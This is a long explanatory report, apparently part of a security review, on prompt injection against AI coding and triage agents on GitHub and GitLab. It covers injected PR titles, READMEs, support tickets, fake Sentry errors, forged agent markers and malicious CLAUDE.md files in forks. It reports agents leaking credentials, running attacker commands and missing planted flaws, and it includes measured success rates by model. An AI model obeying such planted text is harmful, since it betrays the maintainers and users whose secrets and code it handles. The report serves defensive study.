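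Exclusions still help keep sensitive files out of everyday chat and code suggestions, but they can't keep a secret from a hijacked agent that has a shell. They also apply only to files and directories, so a maintainer can't use them to keep Oz's issues and comments from an agent.

### Indexes and caches shared between repositories

AI products also keep their own copies of what they read. Some build an index of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage and let the software find related code. Others store summaries or rules that the agent worked out from earlier tasks. The platform doesn't check permissions when an agent reads from such a copy, so the product's maker has to decide in which repositories an agent can use it and when to delete it.

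GitLab's plan for file exclusion dealt with part of this by leaving excluded files out of the index. The plan also listed deleting existing copies within 30 minutes of a rule change as nice to have, but didn't require it in the first version.

Copilot Memory, a GitHub feature in public preview, stores details that Copilot has worked out about a repository. As of September 2026, GitHub said the cloud agent could use those details when working "in that repository". This suggests that Copilot doesn't use what it learns in acme/billing when it works on acme/sdk, though GitHub's description isn't a guarantee.

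It is unclear what Bugbot, Cursor's code review agent, can read. In *Request for Documentation*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer explains that his company's compliance rules allow only certain repositories to be processed together. Bugbot may process repository A with B, and B with C, but never A with C. Information from A must also not reach C through B.

Ordinary permissions can't express this rule. A developer might be allowed to read all three repositories, and an agent could review each of them separately, with every request passing the platform's check. But if an agent such as Bugbot learned a rule from A while reviewing code in B, remembered it, and later applied it in C, information would have moved from A to C even though the agent never had both repositories open at once.

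The customer understood from Cursor's public documentation that a team turns Bugbot on for each repository separately, and that Bugbot fetches additional context as it works and stores its findings and learned rules. Team Rules, which a company writes itself, can apply to every repository in a team. He couldn't find out whether Bugbot's tools can read other repositories connected to the same Cursor organization, or whether it keeps embeddings, summaries or caches and reuses them elsewhere. He also asked whether Privacy Mode, a Cursor setting, separates repositories from each other or only governs training and retention.

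Cursor's staff didn't answer these questions in the thread, including the customer's question about whether separate Cursor organizations would be enough to keep A and C apart. They said the questions deserved a formal written response and sent him to the company's security team. Nothing in the thread suggests that Bugbot mixes data between repositories. But other customers can't see the security team's reply, so a company with a similar rule has to ask Cursor directly.

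## Who can write where agents read

Permissions determine what an agent can read, but who can write that text varies by item. If acme uses GitLab's support-desk feature, for example, someone with only an email address can add text to the private acme/billing project.

The table lists the usual writers and readers for a public project that accepts outside contributions. A dependency is a package of other people's code that the project installs.

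| Where the text is | Who can write it | Whose agent usually reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Issues | Any account | The maintainers' triage agents, and coding agents that someone assigns to the issue |
| Comments | Any account | The maintainers' agents that work in the thread |
| Pull request titles and descriptions | Any account | The maintainers' review and CI agents |
| Code and commit messages in a pull request from a fork | Any account | The maintainers' review and CI agents |
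| README and other merged files | People with write access | Visitors' agents, and the project's own |
| Wiki | On GitHub, only collaborators by default; any account if a maintainer has opened editing to everyone | Any agent that a user points to the page |
| Dependencies | The maintainers of another project | The agents of everyone who installs them |

In April 2026, the security researcher Aonan Guan and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University showed that three agents would leak credentials after reading such text. According to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review inserted a pull request's title into the system prompt, where the developer's own instructions belong, so a malicious title could make it post its credentials in a comment as if they were findings. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its API key in an issue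 comment after reading a fake section of instructions. For GitHub's Copilot agent, Guan hid text in an issue, and the attack began when an unsuspecting person assigned the issue to Copilot.

Commit messages are easier to overlook. The Decoder's *AI agents in GitHub and GitLab workflows create new enterprise security risks* reports Aikido Security's warning that text from commits, issues and pull requests goes directly into agents' prompts on both platforms. If Dana merges Oz's pull request, Oz's commit messages normally become part of the history of acme/sdk, and an agent may read them years later.

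### READMEs and issues face opposite ways

Maintainers write a repository's README for visitors, who can open issues for the maintainers to read. Agents at a company like acme read both. When Dana's agent reads the README of other/lib to find out how to install it, an attack would have to come from the people who run other/lib. When acme's triage agent reads Oz's issue on acme's own repository, an attack can come from anyone with an account.

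The README route is more work for the attacker, who has to control a project and wait for somebody's agent to visit, but it can do serious damage. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers at Mozilla's Zero Day Investigative Network built a repository that contained no malicious code for a human or agent to find. Its README gave normal-looking setup instructions. A Python package failed on first use, and its error message included a setup command for the user to run, which fetched the harmful code from outside. The agent followed the instructions, ran the command to fix the error, and gave the attacker a connection to the developer's machine with the developer's privileges. Agents therefore also read program output, and whoever wrote the program controls what that output contains.

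Repository owners can also write issues that target other people's agents. Nakibly and Babo found an account that had filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories. The issue contained hidden instructions for any agent that took up the work to first star the account's projects and follow the account. Partly because of cases like this, Nakibly and Babo count text as an attack if it is meant to make somebody else's agent act against that person's interests, regardless of who wrote the text.

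### Outsiders' text in private projects

In the earlier count, acme/billing's exposure was nobody, because only members of acme could write there. A support desk would let outsiders write there too. As of October 2026, GitLab's *Use Service Desk* describes a feature that turns incoming email into tickets in a project. The sender doesn't need a GitLab account, so strangers can write to a private project as easily as to a public one.

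Tickets are confidential by default, so only project members can see them. This hides one customer's message from other customers, but an agent with a member's permissions can still read it. The Developer role that GitLab gives a flow's service account is enough to open the ticket list.

GitLab also shows the customer's messages under the name of its own Support Bot, so a filter that checks only the account would classify them as coming from GitLab rather than from an outsider.

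People without accounts can also comment on ordinary issues. As of July 2026, according to GitLab's *External participants*, a project member with at least the Planner role can add people by email address, up to ten per issue, and their email replies become comments. GitLab labels these comments with the sender's address and the words "external participant". Someone who has been removed no longer gets notifications but can still add a comment by replying to an old email.

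Researchers at the security company Cato Networks showed what an outsider could do with a ticket. Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025), in *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian’s Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, used Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for customer requests. Atlassian had launched an MCP server for its products only the month before, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* noted. The attack went as follows:

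1. An outsider submits a support ticket that contains planted instructions.
2. A support engineer asks an AI assistant, connected through the MCP server, to process the ticket.
3. The assistant follows the instructions with the engineer's permissions and reads internal data that the outsider can't see.
4. The assistant writes the data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

The engineer had access to the MCP server and the outsider didn't, so the outsider used the ticket both to get instructions to the assistant and to get internal data back. Waizel and colleagues presented one demonstration and did not measure how often the attack succeeds, and Cato sells a product that blocks such tool calls. But the weakness they describe arises wherever the same assistant can access both customers' text and internal data, not only in Atlassian's products.

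Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how an email to a company's support address can reach Cursor, an AI code editor. Many companies automatically copy customer tickets from a support service such as Zendesk into Jira, where their developers pick up work. When a developer asks Cursor to help with a ticket, Cursor reads what the customer wrote. In one test, Cursor refused a direct request for keys stored in the repository, then complied when the researcher reworded the ticket. In a second test, Cursor found dummy cloud credentials elsewhere on the machine, although a setting called External-File Protection was on. Cursor prepared to send the credentials but didn't send them, because the researcher had disabled automatic approval as a precaution.

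Cursor replied that this was a known issue and recommended connecting only to MCP servers that access trusted content. That advice is hard to follow with a ticket tracker, which holds both colleagues' notes and customers' emails.

An outsider may be able to write where a company's agent reads without contacting the company. Software often reports its crashes to Sentry using a credential that anyone can find. In June 2026, Tenet Security showed that an outsider could use this credential to submit a fake error, which a developer's agent would then try to fix. The commands planted in the error looked just like Sentry's own advice on fixing errors, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that agents ran the attacker's code on the developer's machine even when instructed to ignore such text.

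According to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports*, Tenet identified 2,388 organizations with exposed credentials, and AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran its test code. These figures come from Tenet itself, which has released a tool to defend against the attack. Sentry added a content filter after Tenet reported the problem.

### A census of hidden text

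Demonstrations prove that an attack can work, but they are poor evidence of how many people try it. Nakibly and Babo measured this on public GitHub by searching for text that an agent receives but a person doesn't see. In issues, pull requests and comments, they looked for HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display. In READMEs, they also looked for invisible characters, text the same colour as the background and elements hidden by style rules.

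The study collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95.1 million. It added about 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events, to extend the data back to August 2025 and include comments and reviews. It separately collected the READMEs of the two million repositories with the most stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

The researchers tried a simpler keyword search on a month of data, using 3,721 phrases typical of injections. After they removed the output of review tools and text by repository owners, 123 candidates remained. Of these, 116 were false alarms, many from people discussing prompt injection or testing for it. The researchers therefore searched for concealment first and used language models to judge what they found.

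| Selection | Items |
|---|---|
| All issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Those with hidden text, after a filter for routine bot markers | 4,902,477 |
| Those that a fast model flagged as possible injections | 34,448 |
| Those that a stronger model kept | 13,141 |
| Those with hidden text from outside the project's templates | 5,251 |
| Those that survived manual review | 2,281 |

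The template check removed 60% of what the stronger model had kept. Many projects provide a template for new issues or pull requests, often with guidance in HTML comments, and GitHub copies it into each new item. If acme's pull request template contains a hidden instruction for agents to identify themselves, every pull request from Oz will contain that instruction under Oz's name. Nakibly and Babo compared the hidden text with every version of each project's templates since August 2025 and discarded 7,890 items whose hidden text came entirely from templates.

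They then read all 5,251 remaining items in context. The largest group they discarded was 1,901 false positives and owners' tests of their own agents. They also discarded 1,028 markers that only ordinary software read or for which they could find no reader, 30 attacks on automated workflows without an AI agent, and 11 declared security tests. The models' verdicts alone would have been badly wrong. Of the 1,019 remaining items that the stronger model had labelled as attacks, only 32 were attacks. Another 11 attacks were among items it had labelled differently.

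The 2,281 findings come from 435 repositories, at a rate of about 16 per million items. They fall into four categories:

| Category | Findings | Share | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-party orchestration: a project coordinates its own agents | 1,519 | 67% | Issues and comments |
| Content override: someone steers what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | Pull requests |
| Defensive text: someone restricts, identifies or traps agents | 345 | 15% | Pull requests |
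| Attack | 43 | 2% | Issues |

Content override is mostly mundane. About 40% of it configures a team's AI reviewer, and 43 items are only requests for the review in Japanese. A few projects use it for advertising. One asks agents to put its promotional header on every file they create, even in other people's projects. Much of the defensive text tells agents to leave alone the part of a pull request that a human should fill in.

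Nakibly and Babo found hidden text for agents in 107 repositories among the two million READMEs, but attacks in only four. Those four contained two distinct attacks, each with a copy in a renamed repository. They also checked 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories, in case attackers preferred obscure ones, and found no attacks. These low counts are roughly what one would expect if few maintainers want to attack their own visitors.

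### The 43 attacks

Of the 43 attacks outside READMEs, 39 were in issues, four in pull requests and none in comments. Finding none in comments is weak evidence that there were none, since Nakibly and Babo could see comments only through GH Archive. By August 2026 the archive held about 2% as many issues as their own collection. It also lacked the text of pull requests after early October 2025.

Of the 43 attacks, 24 targeted an agent that the project runs (17 triage, five CI and two review agents). The other 19 targeted any agent that happened to read the item. Of all 43, 19 were on repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic. In nine, the attacker named the agent's actual tools or output fields, and so had evidently read the project's workflow files first.

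The most common aim was stealing secrets, which 19 attacks attempted. Sixteen tried to get the agent to do an unrelated task, and eleven of these were the one account's requests for stars. The remaining eight tried to forge the agent's verdict, for example by getting a triage agent to report that an issue had passed its checks.

Apart from the eleven, and two more from repository owners' accounts, the attacks came from outsiders. Of these 30 attacks, 29 came from accounts with no association with the project, and the account behind the other no longer exists. Apparently none of these attackers had earned the CONTRIBUTOR label first. The accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack, so most weren't throwaways. Some of the attackers may have been security researchers, because six attacks sent data to services that researchers often use for testing. Nakibly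 and Babo counted these six anyway, because those services can receive real secrets.

On November 10, 2026, the hidden text was still intact in 34 of the 43 items. Eight items had been deleted, seven of them because the bait account's own repositories had disappeared, so only one attacked project had removed the item. Maintainers had closed some of the others, but an agent can still read a closed issue.

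From June to September, the rate of hidden text for agents rose from 7.0 to 15.4 findings per million new issues and pull requests. The growth came mainly from projects coordinating their own agents, a category that rose from 1.9 to 10.1 findings per million, and not from attacks. There were 15 attacks in June, five in July, eight in August and four in September. Without the bait account, June also had four.

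### Coordination markers that anyone can type

In the project marcusquinn/aidevops, several AI workers share the same issues. Before taking an issue, a worker posts a hidden comment to claim it, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. The worker that posted the first claim gets the issue. Other projects use hidden comments to record a task's progress or to route an issue to a particular agent. In 986 of the 1,519 findings, a language model reads the hidden comment as an instruction, and in the other 533 a script reads it.

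Nakibly and Babo traced 94% of these markers to owners, members, collaborators and project leads. But a comment has the same form whoever writes it, and anyone can view the raw text of a public thread. If acme used such markers on acme/sdk, Oz could copy the format and post one, and an agent that checked only the format would treat it like Dana's.

A forged approval could do much more harm than a forged claim, which might only keep acme's agents away from an issue. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, readiness to merge or a bypassed check.

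Nobody has shown that a forgery would work on these projects. It would depend on whether the agent or script checks who wrote the marker, and Nakibly and Babo didn't audit the code for such checks. They also found no attack that copied a marker a project uses. The closest was a hidden note in Microsoft's agent-framework project. It was disguised as an internal message to the triage agent, but the attacker had made up the format.

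Nakibly and Babo recommend accepting markers only from the project's own bots and trusted accounts, and suggest the author association as one way to check. However, GitHub shows an organization's member as a CONTRIBUTOR if the membership is private. A check that accepted only members would therefore ignore markers from some of acme's own staff, while one that also accepted contributors would accept Oz's markers as soon as Dana had merged a fix from Oz. For anything that grants permission, Nakibly and Babo prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status.

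### Replaying the attacks

To estimate whether the 43 attacks could succeed, Nakibly and Babo replayed them offline against five models. Each model played the kind of agent that the attack targeted, with a short system prompt and four mock tools that recorded its requests without carrying them out. It received every item twice, once as raw text and once without the HTML comments, for 430 runs in all. An action counted as a successful attack only if the model didn't also take it when the comments were removed.

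| Model | Carried out the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection | Gave no answer with comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 16 | 24 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 43 | 22 | 0 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 of 43 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 43 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five models, followed four of the eight attempts to forge a verdict and four of the 19 attempts to steal secrets. Seven of these eight failures happened when it was acting as a triage agent, which is a problem because a small, cheap model is the natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue. With the HTML comments removed, no model carried out any of the attacks, but removing them would also delete the hidden instructions that projects write for their own agents.

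When a model gives no answer, both the attack and the agent's real task fail. Opus gave no answer in about half of its runs on the raw text. An outsider who can't take over such an agent may still be able to stop it from sorting an issue.

The four zeros in the first column may understate how often those models fail. Each model faced each attack only once, and a model with a true failure rate of 7% would get through 43 independent tries without a failure about one time in twenty. Nakibly and Babo judged multi-step attacks only on the first step, and their prompts only approximated those the projects use. The attackers also had no chance to revise their text, whereas in tests by Zenity Labs, Cursor refused the first wording and followed a later one.

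### Attacks in plain sight

An attacker needs to hide an instruction only if a person is likely to read it before the agent acts, and a triage agent may act before anyone does. But Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text, so they would have missed Guan's attack through a pull request title. They excluded injections in visible titles even when the same item contained unrelated hidden markers. The README in Mozilla's demonstration was also visible.

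The researchers didn't search commit messages, code, or the instruction files that agents load as guidance from a project. Even in issues, they looked only for HTML comments and not for invisible characters. They argue that this misses little, because 105 of the 107 repositories with findings in their READMEs used HTML comments. But maintainers wrote almost all of that text for harmless reasons, so it is weak evidence of how an attacker would hide something in an issue. No later step could catch an attack that the models missed during screening.

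Some hidden attacks fell outside the census because no AI agent was involved. Owen (2026), in *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means*, reports that Radware, the security company where Nakibly and Babo work, found that someone had posted at least 83 issues, pull requests and comments to 61 public repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on September 1. Each contained a hidden command for workflows that paste such text directly into shell code. Radware found evidence that the commands ran in two cases. The campaign produced nearly twice as many posts as all the attacks on agents in the census. A project that guards only its agents against hidden text leaves its ordinary automation open to this kind of attack.

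The census also covers only public GitHub, so it leaves out emailed tickets in private projects and fake errors in Sentry. Assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's code during Tenet's own test, but how often real attackers use emailed tickets or fake errors is unknown.

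## Instruction files and shared agents supplied by outsiders

The instruction files that Nakibly and Babo left out of their census have different names in different tools. A project might use its file to set a coding style or to list what a reviewer should check. OpenAI's Codex looks for AGENTS.md, Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md, and Gemini CLI looks for GEMINI.md. Code editors such as Cursor use rule files instead. As of November 2026, Anthropic said that Claude reads CLAUDE.md on every run.

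Agents give instruction files more authority than issues or comments, because a project's rules are of little use if the agent can ignore them. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues call this operator-level trust in *GitInject* (2026). They note that Anthropic's workflow for GitHub tells the model to "always read and follow" CLAUDE.md, while a pull request's description arrives as ordinary user text.

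This works well as long as only maintainers can write the file. But an outsider can put a different version in a fork, and an agent that reviews the outsider's pull request may load that version instead.

### From contribution to review

Most text in a pull request reaches a review agent through the model's prompt, as Microsoft (2026) describes. An instruction file takes a different route. Suppose acme/sdk is on GitHub and has an agent that reviews every pull request automatically:

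1. Oz forks acme/sdk, adds a CLAUDE.md to the fork and submits a pull request. Nobody at acme has merged anything.
2. The workflow checks out the code, which means copying it to the runner, the machine that does the job. It copies the project as it would look after the merge, so Oz's CLAUDE.md is now in the agent's workspace.
3. The agent's software finds CLAUDE.md in the usual place and loads it as the project's guidance, before the model has read any of the pull request.
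4. The model reviews Oz's code while following Oz's instructions.

Only people with write access, such as Dana and Sam, can change the CLAUDE.md on acme/sdk's main branch. Oz can also change the copy on the runner.

A model can learn to distrust a demand in a pull request's description, but it doesn't control step 3, where the software around it selects which files to load as instructions. Once the software loads Oz's file, the model can't distinguish it from one the owner wrote, according to Isbarov and colleagues.

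### Attacks on live workflows

Isbarov and colleagues tested this on GitHub itself. Their software creates a public repository, installs a real workflow and submits an attack through a pull request or an issue. It waits for GitHub to run the workflow, checks what happened and deletes the repository. The researchers tried eleven attacks on five workflows, which used agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. They ran each attack five times against each model they tested it on.

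Ten of the eleven attacks worked against at least one model. The exception was an attempt to steal a token through the text of an issue. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated high-severity. Cline's agent, for example, revealed the names of the owner's private repositories in response to an issue.

Six of the eleven attacks used instruction files, and each worked in at least one test. Three aimed to make the reviewer miss a flaw. In one, the pull request added a security module with a subtle weakness, along with a CLAUDE.md that said a separate team reviewed that kind of code. Claude reported unrelated problems but not the weakness. When the researchers left out the CLAUDE.md, Claude caught the weakness. This kind of attack is hard to notice because the agent runs no strange commands and posts what looks like a normal review.

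The other three attacks aimed to steal credentials. By default, GitHub's checkout step leaves the workflow's GITHUB_TOKEN on the runner, where an agent can find it and post it in a public comment. One attack also tried to steal the key that Gemini CLI uses to call Google's models. The request for that key failed every time it was placed in a pull request's description, but the same request worked every time in GEMINI.md.

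The table shows the number of attacks that worked against each model. It excludes both the runs with Cline's agent and an attack that only increased the owner's bill.

| Model | Through pull request or issue text | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
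| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models resisted everything in the first column, but seven followed the instruction files. The newest Claude and GPT models in the test resisted both kinds, while the newest Gemini model did not, so a project can't assume that switching to a newer model will solve the problem. Nakibly and Babo's replay used even newer Claude and GPT models but didn't include instruction files.

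With only five runs, an attack that succeeds 43% of the time could plausibly fail every time. To check whether the results depended on exact wording, the researchers had a model rewrite two attacks in ten ways each and tried the rewrites on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All 20 versions worked when placed in CLAUDE.md and failed when placed in the pull request's description.

The researchers also repeated two of the Claude Code attacks on GitLab and on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Both attacks worked in all five runs on each platform when the malicious instructions were in CLAUDE.md. When the instructions were in the description, both attacks failed on GitLab, but on Hugging Face the token theft worked every time and the attack on the reviewer's judgment worked once. The researchers wrote the GitLab pipeline themselves, so these results are not evidence about GitLab's own agents.

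### Which projects the results apply to

Isbarov and colleagues studied only fully automated review, where an outsider's pull request starts the agent without a maintainer's approval. GitHub can require that approval, but the requirement prevents these attacks only if the maintainer refuses.

The researchers also changed the Gemini workflow's trigger. Google's example uses an event that doesn't give pull requests from forks access to the repository's secrets. The researchers replaced it with one that does, an option Google documents with a security warning. The theft of the Gemini key depends on this change, though the researchers argue that a project that wants automatic reviews for outsiders would naturally make it.

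Anthropic's defaults are stricter than the setting in the study. As of November 2026, Anthropic said its GitHub action, the packaged workflow step that runs Claude, does not start for a user without write access unless the maintainers make an exception. GitHub also withholds secrets from fork pull requests on public repositories, so Anthropic's example review runs only on branches within the same repository. The Claude results therefore matter most to projects that have relaxed these limits. They may also matter when someone with write access, like Dana, asks Claude to look at Oz's pull request.

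In September 2026, a search of GitHub found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's and 1,600 that mention Google's. These numbers show how common the agents are, but not how many review strangers' code unattended.

### Why simulators miss these attacks

Many tests of prompt injection use a simulator, in which mock tools return made-up results to the agent. Isbarov and colleagues ran three well-known simulators on 69 attack channels, each combining an attack, a model and a job such as reviewing a pull request. On live GitHub, 14 of the 69 succeeded.

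| Simulator | Live successes detected | False alarms | Agreement with live results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 of 14 | 8 of 55 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 of 14 | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The last column is misleading. InjecAgent and ToolEmu matched the live results more often than AgentDojo only because they predicted that every attack would fail, and most did.

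The simulators missed attacks because their mock command shell lacks the files that a real runner has. If a model follows the attacker's instructions and looks for the token that the checkout step left behind, the mock shell returns nothing and the simulator records a failed attack. The simulators also raised false alarms because a real runner hides some credentials from the agent and blocks some outgoing traffic, which stops attacks that succeed in the simulator.

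GitHub's own rules can also stop an attack that seems workable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggested hiding instructions in the logs of a failed test. The attack worked in all five attempts from the repository owner's account, but the workflow never started when the attack came from a fork.

The size of the gap partly reflects the researchers' choice of attacks, because six of the ten tasks they began with depend on things that exist only on a live runner. They say a simulator with a more realistic runner would do better. Nakibly and Babo's replay counted what each model tried to do, so it is better evidence about the models than about whether a real runner would have stopped an attack.

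### Defences and their cost

Isbarov and colleagues then tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive by pull request. They also measured how the defences affected five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation.

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| Don't leave the token on the runner | 5 of 5 | 6 of 9 |
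| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 of 5 | 5 of 9 |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 4 of 5 | 3 of 9 |
| Review only trusted authors' pull requests | 4 of 5 | 0 of 9 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 4 of 5 | 9 of 9 |
| The first three defences together | 4 of 5 | 2 of 9 |
| The first three plus the author filter | 3 of 5 | 0 of 9 |

Any project can adopt the first defence, since it takes a one-line change to the checkout step and had no downside in the test. Restricting tools also stops the theft of the Gemini key, but it doesn't prevent the reviewer from being manipulated into missing a flaw, because that attack doesn't require tools. Neither defence stopped any of the four attacks on the reviewer's judgment.

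Removing Markdown files stops the three of those that use instruction files, but the agent also loses the maintainers' own CLAUDE.md and can't properly review changes to documentation. The defence may not last, because providers keep adding features that a Markdown filter would miss. For example, Gemini CLI can load custom commands from another type of file, and Anthropic's action supports custom tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers didn't test these as routes for an attack.

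The author filter has a perfect score because every attack in the test came from someone outside the trusted list. It gets that score by denying outsiders an automated review, which is what many public projects wanted the agent for. It also can't protect against a bad instruction file that someone has already merged.

Two attacks still worked when the first three defences were combined. One is a pull request description that persuades the agent to approve a flawed change. The other is a very long description that makes the agent do a lot of work, costing the owner $1.11 per pull request with Claude Opus 4.7.

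Preventing the agent from merging didn't stop any of the nine attacks. A person then has to make the final decision, but may base it on a misleading review.

### Loading from the base branch

Another defence is to load instruction files only from the base branch, which the pull request asks to change. The agent would follow the version that acme's maintainers had already accepted, but could still read Oz's CLAUDE.md as part of the proposed change. The drawback seems small, because a legitimate edit to the file would just not apply until someone merged it. Isbarov and colleagues didn't test this defence, but Anthropic has adopted it for some files.

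Anthropic did so because of a flaw involving .mcp.json, a file that lists MCP servers for Claude Code to use. Anthropic's action checked out the pull request's branch, read this file and enabled every server on the list. An outsider could use the file to run code on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets without influencing the model. The attack required a privileged user or an automatic trigger to start the action.

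According to NVD's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, version 1.0.74 fixes this by restoring .mcp.json and the .claude folder from the base branch before Claude starts. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* lists 1.0.78 as the fixed version, so that version or a later one is safer. The NVD entry doesn't mention CLAUDE.md, so it is unclear whether the fix covers that file. A project that depends on this protection should test it.

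OSV's *GHSA-8q5r-mmjf-575q* (2026), a June advisory, says projects that referred to the action by a general label such as "v1" received the fix automatically. Projects that had pinned a vulnerable version, a common precaution against unexpected changes, had to update the action themselves.

Google made a related change to Gemini CLI in April 2026. Previously, when the program ran unattended, it trusted whatever folder it was in and loaded configuration and environment variables from it, even if the folder contained a stranger's pull request. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this affected Gemini CLI versions before 0.39.1 and versions of its GitHub action before 0.1.22. Workflow owners now have to configure folder trust themselves. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) rates the flaw, together with a related one in the tool restrictions, at the maximum severity of 10.

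As of August 2026, according to Gemini CLI's *Trusted Folders*, the program doesn't connect to MCP servers or load custom commands in an untrusted folder, and it asks before using any tool. The list of restrictions doesn't make clear whether the project's own GEMINI.md still loads. Nobody is there to approve tools during an unattended run, so maintainers may be tempted to mark the folder as trusted to get their reviewer working again. That would restore the program's full functionality, but also the risk from Oz's files.

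### Reviewing a pull request on your own machine

Claude Code also asks users whether they trust a folder when they first start it there. The original question didn't properly explain that answering yes would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without further confirmation. Anthropic has since reworded the question, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025).

The answer also covers any branch the user checks out later. A researcher reported this to Anthropic as a security problem, according to Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*. Anthropic replied that it was "working as designed" and that the code editor VS Code treats trust the same way. So if Dana trusted the acme/sdk folder months ago and now checks out Oz's pull request to try it, Claude Code can apply Oz's configuration without asking again.

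Anthropic therefore treats a stranger's configuration as a vulnerability on the runner but as the user's responsibility on a laptop. One argument for the distinction is that Dana chose to check out the branch. But Dana may have done so to find out whether Oz's code was safe, and a laptop often holds more valuable credentials than a runner.

### Agents from GitLab's AI Catalog

A project's own members sometimes bring in an outsider's instructions, for example by copying editor rule files from public collections. In AIShellJack, a 2025 study cited by Isbarov and colleagues, researchers planted instructions in rule files from one such collection, and Copilot and Cursor ran the malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. A team can at least read a copied file before using it, and the original author can't change the copy afterwards.

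GitLab's AI Catalog lets users publish agents for others to enable. GitLab's *Admin Control to Restrict External/Public Catalog Content* explains that the catalog showed public agents from any GitLab user, and that a project's maintainers could enable one without an administrator's approval. The agent's author could then change the file that defines its skills at any time. Customers had no reliable way to review the version they were using or to keep it from changing.

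Suppose acme is on GitLab and a maintainer of acme/billing enables an agent that Oz published. Even if the maintainer checked the agent carefully, Oz can rewrite it a month later without having any role in acme. If the agent runs as a flow, composite identity still limits what it can read. But Oz writes the agent's actual instructions, so Oz doesn't have to hide instructions in an issue and hope the agent obeys them.

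At least one company shut down its trial of GitLab's agent platform after finding an outsider's hackathon agent in its group, according to GitLab's *PMM What's Shipping*. In 2026, GitLab introduced two settings for administrators and the owners of top-level groups. One limits the catalog to GitLab's own agents and those that belong to the group, and prevents anyone in the group from enabling external agents. GitLab also planned to prevent users from running external agents, which should stop any that a maintainer had enabled earlier. GitLab records the use of this setting in its audit logs.

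The other setting prevents users from creating or enabling any custom agents and flows, leaving only centrally approved ones. A company that builds its own agents but doesn't want agents from strangers would use only the first setting.

The first setting blocks every outside agent, including useful ones. If customers could pin a version of an agent they had reviewed, they could keep using it without trusting its author's later changes. But they would have to install security fixes themselves, as the projects that had pinned Anthropic's action did.

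## Who can start an agent

By default, Anthropic's GitHub action doesn't start for someone without write access. This is a trigger rule, which limits who can start an agent but not whose text the agent reads once it is running. If Oz, who lacks write access, asks for Claude in a comment on acme/sdk, nothing happens. If Dana, who has write access, asks for Claude in a thread that Oz started, the agent starts and may read everything Oz wrote there.

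### What GitHub gives each run

Each workflow in GitHub Actions lists the events that start it, such as a new issue or a push. The event also affects which credentials the run receives. git.cynarski.dev's *Triggers and Privilege* (2026), a short security reference, sets out the usual arrangement:

| Event | Who can cause it | Workflow's token | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| push | People with write access | Read and write | Yes |
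| pull_request, from a branch in the same repository | People with write access | Read and write | Yes |
| pull_request, from a fork | Anyone | Read-only | No |
| pull_request_target | Anyone | Read and write | Yes |
| issues, issue_comment | Anyone | Read and write | Yes |

Maintainers can reduce the token's permissions in the workflow file, for example by letting it write to issues but only read code.

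The two pull request events get different access because they run different code. With pull_request, GitHub runs the workflow as it would look after the merge, so Oz can change both the workflow and the programs it runs. GitHub therefore withholds the secrets and provides only a read-only token, which leaves malicious code little to steal. But a read-only token can't label a pull request or comment on it, and GitHub (2021) says it added pull_request_target for those jobs. That event runs the workflow from the base repository, which Oz can't change, and gives it a token that can write. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, GitHub trusts such a run as much as a push, which only collaborators can make.

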